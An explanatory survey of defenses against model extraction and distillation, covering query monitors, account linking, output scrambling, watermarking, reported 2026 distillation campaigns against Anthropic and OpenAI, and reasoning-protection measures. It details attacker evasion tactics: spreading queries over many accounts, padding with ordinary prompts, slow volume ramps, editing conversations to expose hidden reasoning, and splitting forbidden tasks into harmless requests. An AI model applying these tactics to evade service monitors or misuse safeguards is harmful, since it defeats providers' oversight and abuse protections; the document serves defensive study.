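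Even there, an attacker might need only a few real examples. Kariyappa and colleagues built a version of MAZE that uses about 100 of the target's training images to make its generated images more realistic. The copies reached 97% to 100% of the target's accuracy, and the attack needed 2 to 24 times fewer queries than the original MAZE. More realistic images would probably be harder for FlowGuard to detect, though Schwarzer and colleagues did not test this version.

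## Model copying, where the attack queries do not resemble each other

An attacker with enough realistic data can copy a model using queries that look ordinary and differ from each other, so stateless filters and searches for near-duplicates find little. The remaining evidence is a slight difference between the attacker's queries as a group and everyone else's, such as a larger share of maths questions. To detect this difference, a service has to know which queries to group together and combine weak evidence from many of them.

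### The cost of not knowing which queries belong together

Suppose a service gives every query a score, such as how mathematical it is. Honest queries have a known average score and a standard deviation of σ, and the attacker's queries score 0.1σ higher on average. One query reveals almost nothing, because scores vary by much more than that. But the average of n scores has a standard error, or typical chance error, of only σ/√n. If a share ρ of the n queries come from the attacker, they raise the average by 0.1ρσ, which amounts to

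z = 0.1 × ρ × √n

standard errors.

If the service knows that 10,000 queries all came from the attacker, ρ is 1 and z is 10, far more than chance would produce. If the attacker's queries make up 0.5% of all traffic and the service can't separate them, reaching just 3 standard errors takes

n = [3 / (0.1 × 0.005)]² = 36 million queries.

| Attacker's share of the queries added up | Queries needed for 3 standard errors | Attacker's queries among them |
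|---|---|---|
| 100% | 900 | 900 |
| 50% | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| 5% | 360,000 | 18,000 |
| 0.5% | 36 million | 180,000 |

Even rough linking of accounts therefore helps a great deal. If the service can use account records to find a group of accounts in which half the queries are the attacker's, it needs only 3,600 queries to detect the attack. Judging each account separately doesn't work, because an attacker who spreads 10,000 queries over 1,000 accounts leaves a signal of only about 0.3 standard errors in each.

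Collecting 36 million queries may not help either. If the attack makes up 0.5% of traffic, it shifts the overall average by only 0.0005σ, and the start of a school term could easily shift it more by changing what honest customers ask. More traffic reduces random error, but it doesn't remove such changes.

A service with no way to link accounts cannot practically test every possible group of them, because 1,000 accounts contain about 3 × 10⁴¹ different groups of 20. Some innocent groups would also look suspicious by coincidence.

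### Measuring what a group of users could know

In *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017), Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues proposed an early way to shorten this search. They worked with decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple tests, such as whether a customer's income exceeds a set amount. Each path through the tests ends in a leaf, which gives the label.

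Their monitor trains its own tree on the queries and answers of one user or group. It then checks how well that tree sorts a set S of labelled examples from the model's owner. Entropy, H, measures how mixed the labels in a set are. If a tree T sorts S into leaves S₁, S₂ and so on, its information gain is

G(T) = H(S) − Σ (|Sᵢ| / |S|) H(Sᵢ).

The gain is large when each leaf contains mostly one label. The extraction status is this gain divided by the gain of the owner's tree, and it estimates how much of the model the group could have copied. A version that needs fewer resources records the range of values each user has explored in each leaf, and estimates how much of the input space a group's ranges cover together.

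To avoid testing every group, the monitor picks the user who knows the most about the model, then the user who adds the most to that knowledge, and so on. Choosing 20 users out of 1,000 this way takes about 20,000 trials. In a test with ten attackers who had each sent 1,000 queries, this method gave an extraction status of 28% for one user, 51% for three and 69% for five.

The extraction status shows what a group could do by cooperating, but not whether its members do cooperate. Five honest customers with different interests may also cover much of a model between them. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, tested the monitor on image classifiers. It gave honest clients high scores and attacks that used generated images very low ones.

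### Comparing accounts in pairs

FDINet, the defense that Yao and colleagues propose, looks for accounts whose queries differ from the training data in the same way. It compares each query x with typical training images of the class that the model assigned to x:

Iⱼˡ = ‖Fˡ(x) − Fˡ(aⱼ)‖.

Here aⱼ is one of the typical images and Fˡ is the model's internal description of an image at layer l. The CIFAR-10 tests used 100 typical images per class and five layers, so each query had 500 distances. Queries from the same attack tend to have similar distances.

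To decide whether clients u and v are colluding, FDINet runs a t-test on these distances:

t = (x̄ᵤ − x̄ᵥ) / [s √(1/nᵤ + 1/nᵥ)],

where x̄ᵤ and x̄ᵥ are the clients' averages, s is the standard deviation and nᵤ and nᵥ are the numbers of observations. If chance would produce so large a difference less than 5% of the time, FDINet treats the clients as unrelated. Otherwise, it concludes that they are colluding. This puts the burden of proof in an awkward place, because t is usually small when there are few queries. The test then links strangers by default.

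In a simulation with 100 clients, of whom 2 to 20 colluded, the test classified over 91% of pairs correctly. But each client sent 50,000 queries, as many as Mei and colleagues' attacker needed to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier from one account. If that attacker split the 50,000 queries among 100 clients, each would send only 500.

The number of account pairs also grows quickly. A service with 10,000 accounts has about 50 million pairs, so a method that wrongly linked 1% of them would make 500,000 errors. FDINet saves time by first discarding clients whose queries look ordinary, but it can't find colluders who pass that filter. Attackers who passed it by mixing in harmless images needed 2.5 to 5.8 times as many queries in total. At $1.50 per thousand queries, this raises the price of a 50,000-query attack from $75 to at most $436.

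FDINet also had trouble distinguishing two attacks that used images from the same collection. It might likewise link honest customers whose images come from the same source.

### Testing a whole window of traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, avoid choosing accounts by testing all the traffic in a window. Their method is for language models. An encoder turns each prompt into a point, placing prompts with similar meanings close together. The detector then compares the new prompts X with past honest prompts Y, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

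MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

The similarity k is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones. If the two collections have the same distribution, a new prompt is about as similar to the old prompts as to the other new ones, and the result is near zero. The service flags a window if its result is higher than 95% of the results from comparing honest samples with each other.

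The researchers tested 14 combinations of attack and honest traffic, with 1,500 prompts per window. The detector flagged 0.3% of honest windows. It caught 59% of windows in which 5% of the prompts were the attacker's, 93.7% at a 10% share, and all of them at 25% or more. On five of the combinations, increasing the window size from 100 prompts to 1,500 raised the detection rate at a 5% share from 1.2% to 74.4%.

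The detector needs no account information, but a flag doesn't identify the attacker. If 5% of the prompts in a flagged window are the attacker's, the window contains 75 of them and 1,425 prompts from honest customers.

Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who chose prompts that resembled honest ones. In an attack on a film review classifier, this reduced detection of windows with a 5% attacker share from 84% to 70%, but it also reduced the copy's accuracy from 76% to 67%. Contaminating the past traffic weakened detection more. When 1% of that traffic came from the attacker, detection at the same 5% share fell from 60% to 31%. When 5% of it did, the detector missed nearly every such window and flagged 63% of honest ones, because it had learned to treat the mixture as normal.

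### A monitor for real conversations

Most of the honest prompts in those tests came from standard collections, such as film reviews or news articles. Real customers ask about many things, and their interests change. Khilar (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*. On this traffic, a window test like that of Liu and colleagues had a false alarm rate of 11.6%, although its threshold was meant to allow a rate of 1%.

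Khilar assumes that the service knows which prompts came from the same account, but that metadata has failed to link the attacker's accounts to each other. Khilar uses anonymised IP addresses in place of accounts. In each test, 50 of the attacker's accounts replace ordinary ones for a week and send about 1,640 prompts in total. Each sends as many prompts as a typical user, so none stands out by volume.

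The monitor first summarises the topics of each account's prompts as a vector, a list of numbers. It subtracts what the previous four weeks' traffic would predict, along with any shift common to all accounts that week. This leaves a vector yₐ that shows how account a deviates from the rest. For each pair of accounts, the monitor computes the cosine of the angle between their deviations:

Rₐᵦ = (yₐ · yᵦ) / (‖yₐ‖ ‖yᵦ‖).

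The cosine is 1 if both accounts deviate in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The monitor compares the cosines for all pairs of accounts and picks the group whose deviations align most strongly. It scores the group by how much its prompts concentrate on a broad topic without being near-duplicates, and raises an alarm if the score is higher than 99% of past scores.

Dividing by the lengths of the vectors counters attackers who hide their queries among ordinary prompts. If half of each account's prompts are ordinary, the accounts' deviations shrink but still point the same way. Khilar compared this method, called hollowed selection, with an earlier version that gave more weight to accounts with large deviations. Khilar developed both on older data, then ran them once, unchanged, on 17 later weeks. The attacker controlled between a fifth and half of the accounts. The table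 shows how often each version raised an alarm.

| Traffic | Hollowed selection | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with generated maths questions | 100% | 86% |
| The same attack, half ordinary prompts | 57% | 0% |
| Attack with real users' prompts, half of them maths | 4% | 0% |
| Honest customer testing maths problems from ten accounts | 100% | 87% |
| No attack | 1.9% | 1.8% |

When the monitor covered every account that sent at least five prompts a week, hollowed selection caught 96% of the half-disguised attacks. In the older data, methods that judged each account alone caught at most 1% of attacks.

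The result for the honest customer shows that the monitor detects an unusual interest shared by several accounts, whatever the reason. A person would therefore have to review each alarm before the service closed any accounts.

The main test also left out accounts with fewer than ten prompts a week, where Khilar expects a patient attacker to hide. An attacker who spread the same 1,640 prompts across 183 accounts would keep each account below ten. At ten cents per account, the 133 extra accounts would cost $13.30.

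### Finding a few accounts in a large crowd

A large service may have 100,000 accounts, so 50 attacking accounts would be 0.05% of the total. To study smaller shares, Khilar combined accounts from different weeks into larger populations while keeping the attack the same size. The table shows how often the earlier version detected an attack with undisguised maths questions, and how often the attacker's accounts scored above the alarm threshold when Khilar told the monitor which accounts to score.

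| Accounts monitored | Attacker's share | Monitor chooses the accounts | Monitor knows the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 100% |

The evidence was present at every size, but the monitor increasingly selected the wrong accounts to combine. These figures also overstate the monitor's performance, because Khilar set the thresholds using the test traffic, which a real service couldn't do.

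In a simplified analysis, let s be how unusually concentrated the attacker's prompts are, and m the number of features in each account's summary. If the attacker's accounts are already known, the monitor needs s√m to be greater than about 1. If it has to find them among A accounts using the table of cosines, it needs s√m to be greater than about √A. With 10,000 accounts and the same m, s would have to be about 100 times as large.

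Hollowed selection also failed at shares of 2% or less. A version that examined up to 20 groups found nearly all the undisguised attacks, but only with the same favourable thresholds. With thresholds that a service could set in practice, it caught 3% to 10% of half-disguised attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. Khilar found no usable detector for attackers who control 2.5% or less of accounts.

Partial metadata changes this result. Khilar gave the monitor 30% of the attacker's accounts, as if payment or network records had already linked them. Adding the 50 accounts whose deviations were most similar to those of the known accounts recovered 96% to 100% of the attacker's accounts, even among 10,000 accounts. The test used favourable thresholds and assumed that the service knew the size of the attack, but it suggests that a service may need to link only a few of an attacker's accounts to find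 most of the rest.

### Attacks that no query monitor can detect

Khilar also proves a limit that applies to every monitor of this kind. Suppose that groups of honest users sometimes behave exactly as the attacker's accounts do, and that such a group appears in a fraction π of weeks. If a monitor raises false alarms in at most a fraction α of honest weeks, its chance P of detecting the attack satisfies

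P ≤ α / π.

The monitor can't distinguish a week with the attack from an honest week with such a group in it. If it detects the attack with probability P, it also raises a false alarm in those honest weeks with probability P. Its false alarm rate over all honest weeks is therefore at least πP, so πP can't exceed α. With a false alarm limit of 1% and a matching group in one honest week out of five, the monitor can catch at most 5% of attacks.

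An attacker might achieve this by reselling access to the model and keeping the answers to real customers' questions, a practice Anthropic has reported. Khilar did not simulate such relays. They might still be detectable, for example because one account mixes many people's conversations.

The attacker's position is much worse if the service knows which accounts to watch. Suppose a share p of honest prompts concern the topic that the attacker wants. An attacker who sends n prompts can then hide only about

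√[2p(1 − p) n ln(1/α)]

on-topic prompts beyond the pn that honest users would send. Maths made up 1.48% of WildChat prompts. Over 12 weeks at 1,640 prompts a week, the attacker could hide about 51 extra maths prompts, on top of the 291 expected from honest users. Sending four times as many prompts would only double the 51.

By the same theory, a monitor given the attacker's accounts and topic would need only a handful of prompts to detect the attack in which half the prompts were real users' maths questions. Hollowed selection, which ran without this information, detected the attack in 4% of weeks.

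### How much evasion costs the attacker

An attack that avoids detection still fails if the copy learns little. Khilar trained SmolLM2-360M, a small language model that initially solved 3.5% of a set of school maths problems, on 3,000 prompts and answers from each attack. The undisguised attack raised its score by 10.4 percentage points, the half-disguised one by 7.6, and the one with real users' prompts by only 2.2.

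Another attack used a language model to rewrite maths problems in the style of real users. It evaded every detector and raised the score by 4.4 points. That was 42% of the undisguised attack's gain, and no other attack that evaded every detector kept a larger share.

This loss from evasion may not hold elsewhere. The test had 400 problems, so the difference between 4.4 and 10.4 points is about 24 problems. The rewriting model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and just 7.9% of its rewrites passed as real prompts. A stronger model would probably produce more that pass. Evasion also did not reduce the gain when the copy already had the skill and only needed to learn the answer format. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a more capable small model, gained 9.8 points from 100 prompts whether or not half of them were padding.

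An attacker can also increase the volume slowly, so that the attack becomes part of the traffic that sets the alarm threshold. Spreading the increase over eight weeks reduced hollowed selection's detection rate from 98% to 32%. In an earlier test, comparing traffic with an old, fixed set of honest traffic only partly solved this problem.

Khilar suggests that a service could instead test suspicious accounts by slowing them down in randomly chosen weeks. If other accounts then take over their work, the slowed accounts and the others probably belong together. In simulations, the test exposed every attacker who moved work to accounts outside the suspected group. But it takes about three months, and honest teams that shared work between accounts also triggered it 82% to 98% of the time.

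### Answers that are hard to combine

A service can also make it harder to combine answers from several accounts, without knowing which accounts are cooperating. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) does this for encoders, models that return a long list of numbers describing an image. Customers use these numbers to train their own classifiers.

B4B scrambles the numbers differently for each account. For example, it may turn the encoder's output r into

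y = Ar + b,

with a random matrix A and vector b for each account. Someone with a single account loses almost nothing, because all of their outputs remain consistent with each other. An attacker with two accounts gets two incompatible sets of outputs, and has to send the same images through both accounts to learn how to convert one set into the other.

B4B also penalises accounts whose queries are too varied. It divides the space of outputs into 4,096 regions and tracks the fraction E that each account has reached. It then adds noise with standard deviation

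σ = 10⁻⁶ × (10^(7.5E) − 1).

Customers with one task filled less than 30% of the regions, which keeps the noise level σ below 0.0002. About 100,000 varied images fill 80% of the regions and raise σ to 1. A σ of 0.5 was enough to reduce customers' classifiers to guessing.

The table shows the accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers built on the original encoder or on a copy made with 100,000 queries.

| Encoder | Accuracy |
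|---|---|
| Original, without B4B | 90.4% |
| Original, with B4B | 90.2% |
| Copy, without B4B | 68.1% |
| Copy, with B4B, one account | 12.0% |
| Copy, with B4B, two accounts | 39.6% |
| Copy, with B4B, six accounts | 26.6% |

Using two accounts helped the attacker, because each covered less of the space and received less noise. Using more than two accounts made the copy worse again. In the two-account test, the attacker used 10,000 queries from each account to learn the conversion. At that rate, ten accounts would use up all 100,000 queries, and Dubiński and colleagues report that ten accounts left no usable data.

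That result depends on the fixed total number of queries, since an attacker could send more from each account. Learning the conversion might also take fewer queries, because for scrambling of the form Ar + b and outputs of 2,048 numbers, 2,049 suitable images are enough in theory if there is no noise. B4B therefore makes it harder to use many accounts but doesn't prevent it. It also doesn't suit models that return labels or text, because customers couldn't use scrambled ones.

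### Answers that mark the copy

In *DAWN*, Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019) accept that an attacker may succeed and try to make the copy recognisable. Their defense returns wrong labels for a small fraction of queries. A copy trained on the answers learns these errors, so the owner can later check whether a suspected copy repeats them.

DAWN decides which answers to change from the input and a secret key. It computes a hash of the two and treats the first half as a number h between 0 and 2¹²⁸. It marks the answer if

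h < r × 2¹²⁸,

where r is the marking rate, and uses the second half of the hash to choose the wrong label. Everyone who sends the same picture gets the same answer. Spreading queries over many accounts therefore doesn't remove the marks, and comparing the accounts' answers doesn't reveal them.

In one test, an attacker copied a CIFAR-10 classifier with 100,000 queries while DAWN marked 0.109% of the answers, or about 109. The copy was 88.4% accurate and repeated all the marked errors. An unrelated model with a one-in-ten chance of matching each error would repeat half of them less than once in 10²⁵ tries.

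The service needs account records to show whose queries trained the copy. If 35 accounts had shared the attack, each would have received about three marked answers, too few to prove anything. Marking answers 35 times as often would solve this, but it would make 3.8% of every customer's answers wrong. A model with 256 classes needs fewer marks because chance matches are rarer, so it could handle 35 accounts by marking fewer than 1% of answers. For larger numbers of accounts, Szyller and colleagues fall back on phone or card checks at sign-up and on IP addresses to link the accounts.

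An owner who only wants to prove the theft could test the copy on every mark issued, without using account records, but this again dilutes the evidence. If the attacker received 109 of 21,800 marks, an unrelated model that matched one in ten by chance would repeat about 2,180, with a standard error of 44. The copy would repeat about 98 more, a difference of only 2.2 standard errors. The signal would be stronger if accurate models rarely repeated wrong labels by chance.

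DAWN can't identify a copy that the attacker keeps private. An attacker with plenty of real data can also remove the marks by training the copy further or by making a copy of the copy.

### What each method needs to know about the sender

Most of these methods require knowing which queries came from the same account, but not who owns it. Knowing which accounts are linked would help all of them, in different ways.

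| Method | What it uses accounts for | What links between accounts would add |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction status (Kesarwani and colleagues) | Keeping each user's history | Which groups to test |
| FDINet | Comparing clients | Fewer pairs to compare |
| Window test (Liu and colleagues) | Nothing | Windows with a larger share of attack queries |
| Hollowed selection (Khilar) | Summarising each account's interests | A starting point for finding the other accounts |
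| B4B | Scrambling outputs and setting the noise | One noise penalty for all linked accounts |
| DAWN | Tracing a copy to the accounts behind it | Enough marks per attacker at a low marking rate |

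## Language model services and the distillation campaigns against them

Companies that sell access to language models report extraction on a far larger scale than researchers have simulated. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extraction. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million prompt-response exchanges. The attacker in Khilar's simulations had 50 accounts and sent about 1,640 prompts a week.

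### Volume per account

The 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 667 per account. Spread over a month, that is 22 a day, which someone who uses a chatbot at work could easily send. A small company's program could send 667 in an hour. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, and the number of exchanges per account varied widely. Moonshot sent 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each.

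Later reports are detailed enough to calculate daily rates. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes campaigns that the company attributes to additional Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Xiaomi and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). The largest, attributed to Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Later that month, OpenAI announced that it had stopped a campaign against its models. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI traced the first activity to July 1 and counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign.

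| Campaign | Requests counted | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million in a day | over 3,500 | about 850 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 in ten days | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 in 20 days | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot | almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | about 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI | 16,000 in two days | 4,000 | 2 |

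A daily limit might slow accounts like Alibaba's, but it would also affect many businesses. It would not stop Moonshot's accounts, which averaged 56 requests in ten days, too few for PRADA to begin testing them. OpenAI counted only prompts that fitted the extraction pattern, so its 4,000 users may have sent others, but four such prompts per user are too few for most statistical tests.

The campaigns in Anthropic's September report add up to about 190 million exchanges, almost twelve times the February total. Some of that growth may come from better detection. The totals are also a poor measure of how much a copy learned. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days, and Zhipu used most of them to clean up text it had already collected.

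### Linking the accounts

Anthropic linked the February accounts partly through payment and timing, as well as the IP addresses, request metadata and prompts mentioned earlier. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns, which suggested that one operator was balancing the load between them. Moonshot's accounts were harder to link because it used several types.

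Some signals pointed to the company behind the accounts as well as linking the accounts to each other. Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace DeepSeek's campaign to specific researchers there, and that metadata from Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

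The prompts were more alike than a careful attacker's would be. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such prompt is unremarkable, but Anthropic saw variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Alibaba's system added a fixed instruction to every request.

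A defense that ignores metadata could detect this repetition by comparing all prompts, but it would also flag many honest developers, whose apps put the same instructions in front of every user's question. The attack differs because the same instructions come from hundreds of accounts presented as unrelated, and detecting that requires knowing which account sent each prompt.

Anthropic can also justify banning a customer based on evidence of their location or owner, without judging the prompts, because it does not sell access to Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Image classifiers in laboratory tests lack this advantage.

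Banning accounts one at a time achieves little against operators who have spare accounts. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. Alibaba used two main pools of accounts, and when Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Anthropic therefore tries to attribute suspicious activity to an organisation and act against all of its accounts together. OpenAI also bans whole networks, removing thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report.

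Banning linked accounts together removes the attacker's replacement accounts, but it makes linking errors more harmful. An honest customer who shares an address or a reseller with a banned network could lose an account without sending any suspicious prompts. Neither company has published how often this happens.

### Traffic that arrives through resellers

Many customers buy access to a model through a cloud platform or an aggregator, a service that offers many companies' models through one connection. The model's owner then sees the intermediary's account, payment details and network address instead of the customer's.

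A joint US advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (September 2026) warns that distillers benefit from aggregators that automatically obscure user metadata and from a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". The agencies say that distillers deliberately spread their requests over several providers and platforms, and that their systems switch automatically to another route when one is blocked. No single provider therefore sees a whole campaign, and the records that would link its parts belong to different companies.

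Resellers also put many people behind one account. Anthropic found that an account that looked like a single user was relaying requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers, with tens of thousands of messages in a few days. A per-account defense would have treated these requests as one person's history. In February, Anthropic described a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. This mixing hides the attack for the same reason that harmless traffic defeated PRADA when it was applied to all clients' queries together.

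Distillers do not always have to write prompts. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded requests from users of their own models to Claude and kept at least some of the answers. It says SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts that intermediaries had recorded. Anthropic also says MiniMax ran its own reselling service through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which Anthropic takes as evidence that it was meant to collect training data.

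The questions in these exchanges came from real users with real problems, which is close to the situation that Khilar proved no query monitor can detect.

### What the agencies recommend

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that AI companies look for abnormal prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, including heavy use relative to the price of a subscription, new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and traffic on the scale of a large business. The agencies also recommend that companies subtly change their answers to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful, and compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators.

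The suggested usage checks would work better on accounts like Alibaba's at its peak than on accounts that send six requests a day. Altered answers pose the same risk to honest customers as the wrong labels that PRADA can return. The agencies also report that distillers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

Only comparing accounts across companies deals directly with traffic that an attacker has divided among them, and companies have begun to do this. In some of the February cases, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. OpenAI shared information about its July incident with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Such comparisons reduce customers' privacy, because companies can discover that two accounts belong together only by comparing something about them, such as addresses, payment records or prompts.

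### Doubts about who was responsible

A service can block a group of accounts without knowing who runs them, but it needs more evidence to accuse a particular company. Outsiders have seen little of that evidence.

OpenAI said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity, though it was unclear whether all of the activity was related. Johnson points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence. The company told the reporter it was withholding further information "for security reasons". Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions and shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. It has published conclusions and totals for the distillation campaigns, while for a fraud case in the same September report it listed web domains and a network address that others could check.

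There are good reasons to keep the metadata secret. It may contain customers' personal information, and publishing it would show attackers what to change. But secrecy means readers have to trust companies with an interest in the outcome. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the accused companies, and both have called for stronger controls on exports to China.

Shared infrastructure makes attribution even harder. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an investigator who assumed that each network served only one company would blame the wrong company for part of the traffic.

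None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment on OpenAI's accusation but reported no reply.

The US government supports the general accusation. A White House memorandum of April 2026, described by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), found that foreign entities based mainly in China were running industrial-scale campaigns. In September, the three agencies named six companies, including the three from February, and called distillation the core of those companies' development strategy. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, takes a more moderate view. It argues that distillation can bring large gains in a skill for which a laboratory lacks its own training methods, but that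 most distillation is fairly benign work such as processing and refining existing data. Counting exchanges cannot settle this disagreement over how much the copying matters.

### Protecting the model's reasoning

A model's reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, is often the most valuable thing distillers take. In Anthropic's tests, a model trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, by the financial journalist 许, reports these figures and describes the defenses that Anthropic made public in October 2026.

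Some of those defenses act on identity, some on content, and some on what the model reveals.

| Method | What it acts on | What a distiller gains by changing accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising the reasoning | What the model reveals | Nothing |
| Rejecting edited conversations | What the model reveals, and on some models the account's age | Nothing, unless the other account is old enough to be exempt |
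| Letting only the original account use its reasoning | What the model reveals, and identity | Nothing, and the distiller loses use of the reasoning already collected |
| Classifiers for extraction attempts | Content | Nothing |
| Charging for blocked requests | Content | Nothing |
| Lower limits after repeated attempts | Identity | A fresh allowance |
| Bans | Identity | Renewed access |

Developers receive Claude's reasoning in encrypted form, and their programs send it back with each new message so that the model can continue from it. Distillers found that they could get Claude to print the reasoning in readable form by changing the earlier part of a conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that, to prevent this, the service now checks that the reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they differ. Developers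 can choose to have the reasoning removed instead, so that the conversation continues without it.

On four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, the rule covers only accounts created since August 31, 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation abuse among new accounts. Unusually, this use of metadata requires no evidence against a particular customer. It also puts distillers who rotate accounts at a disadvantage, since each replacement account is new. But it makes older accounts more valuable to them. On the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule applies to everyone, so an old account brings no benefit.

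On several Anthropic models, only the account that created a piece of encrypted reasoning, or an account linked to it, can use it. Stateful Detection and PRADA lose their evidence when an attacker switches accounts, but under this rule an attacker who switches after a ban can no longer use the reasoning, because it stays tied to the banned account. The service has to know which account sent a request, but it does not have to identify the account's owner or detect an attack. The rule also protects honest customers, because someone who obtains a leaked transcript cannot read the reasoning in it.

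许 reports that the classifiers judge requests by content in two stages, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. A developer who sends a million requests could have up to 1,000 wrongly blocked. Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since September 24. The company also had to turn away paying distillers, and it says it gave up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began.

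OpenAI made similar changes. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, treats protecting individual requests separately from investigating coordinated campaigns. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) explains that if a customer edits an earlier message, the service drops the reasoning that followed it. A classifier also checks whether the model is leaking reasoning into the commands it sends to other software. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it. The reasoning is often the first sign that an automated agent has stopped following its instructions, so hiding it may let a faulty agent run for longer.

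### What the 90 to 99% measures

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), this was measured by the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, which fell by a factor of 10 to 100.

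This measure is more useful than the number of banned accounts because it tracks what the attackers obtained, and it comes from real attacks instead of a simulation. But Anthropic can count only the tokens taken by distillers it has recognised. If some moved to accounts it has not linked to a campaign, the measured amount would fall even though the copying continued. The figure also combines the effects of all the methods, so it does not separate the contribution of the account rules from that of the classifiers.

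Less data may still be enough for distillation. If a campaign as large as Alibaba's had obtained the same amount of reasoning from each of its 151 million exchanges, cutting the total by 90 to 99% would still leave the equivalent of 1.5 to 15 million exchanges. In its own research, Anthropic found that distillation could bring significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected.

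Distillers can also switch to a less protected model. In its September report, Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills and moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's leading model, because Zhipu's employees judged that those models had weaker safeguards. A fall in extraction from one model therefore does not mean an equal fall overall.

In an internal OpenAI test, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. However, the average success rate across many techniques can be low even when one of them works reliably. Anthropic caught a laboratory that had tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, and the laboratory used the few that worked in a larger attack.

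It is also uncertain how much the hidden reasoning helps a distiller. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers usually test a copy too early, because a real distiller would go on to train it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct solutions to problems. Some defenses that looked effective straight after distillation failed after this further training. Simple attacks using only data easily available from current services improved a model's reasoning as much as attacks that extracted the full hidden reasoning.

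OpenAI, by contrast, found that student models learned more from exact reasoning than from summaries, and O'Shei reports that they kept this advantage after some reinforcement learning. The two results may be compatible, since OpenAI did only light further training and tested programming and cybersecurity, where the details of the reasoning may matter more. If Javaheri and colleagues are right about heavier training, summaries mainly raise the distiller's computing costs. These researchers suggest that defenses acting on a whole batch of queries might work better than changes to single answers. The defender would have to identify which queries belong to the batch, which is hard when the distiller uses thousands of accounts.

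### Harmful work divided into harmless requests

People who want a model's help with something forbidden can also split the work into requests that each look harmless and whose purpose is clear only in combination. This can be harder to detect than distillation, because a harmful project may need only a handful of answers, while a distiller needs thousands. The requests may also have little in common, so a search for similar prompts would not group them.

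A service can search a customer's history for a harmful project split into harmless steps, as the defense in the 2025 benchmark *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* does. That defense searches one user's history at a time. If someone sends each step from a different account, each history contains only one harmless request, and no judge can recover the plan from it. Searching all customers' prompts for steps that fit together would cover projects divided among accounts, but it would also produce many false matches, because honest customers make the same harmless requests.

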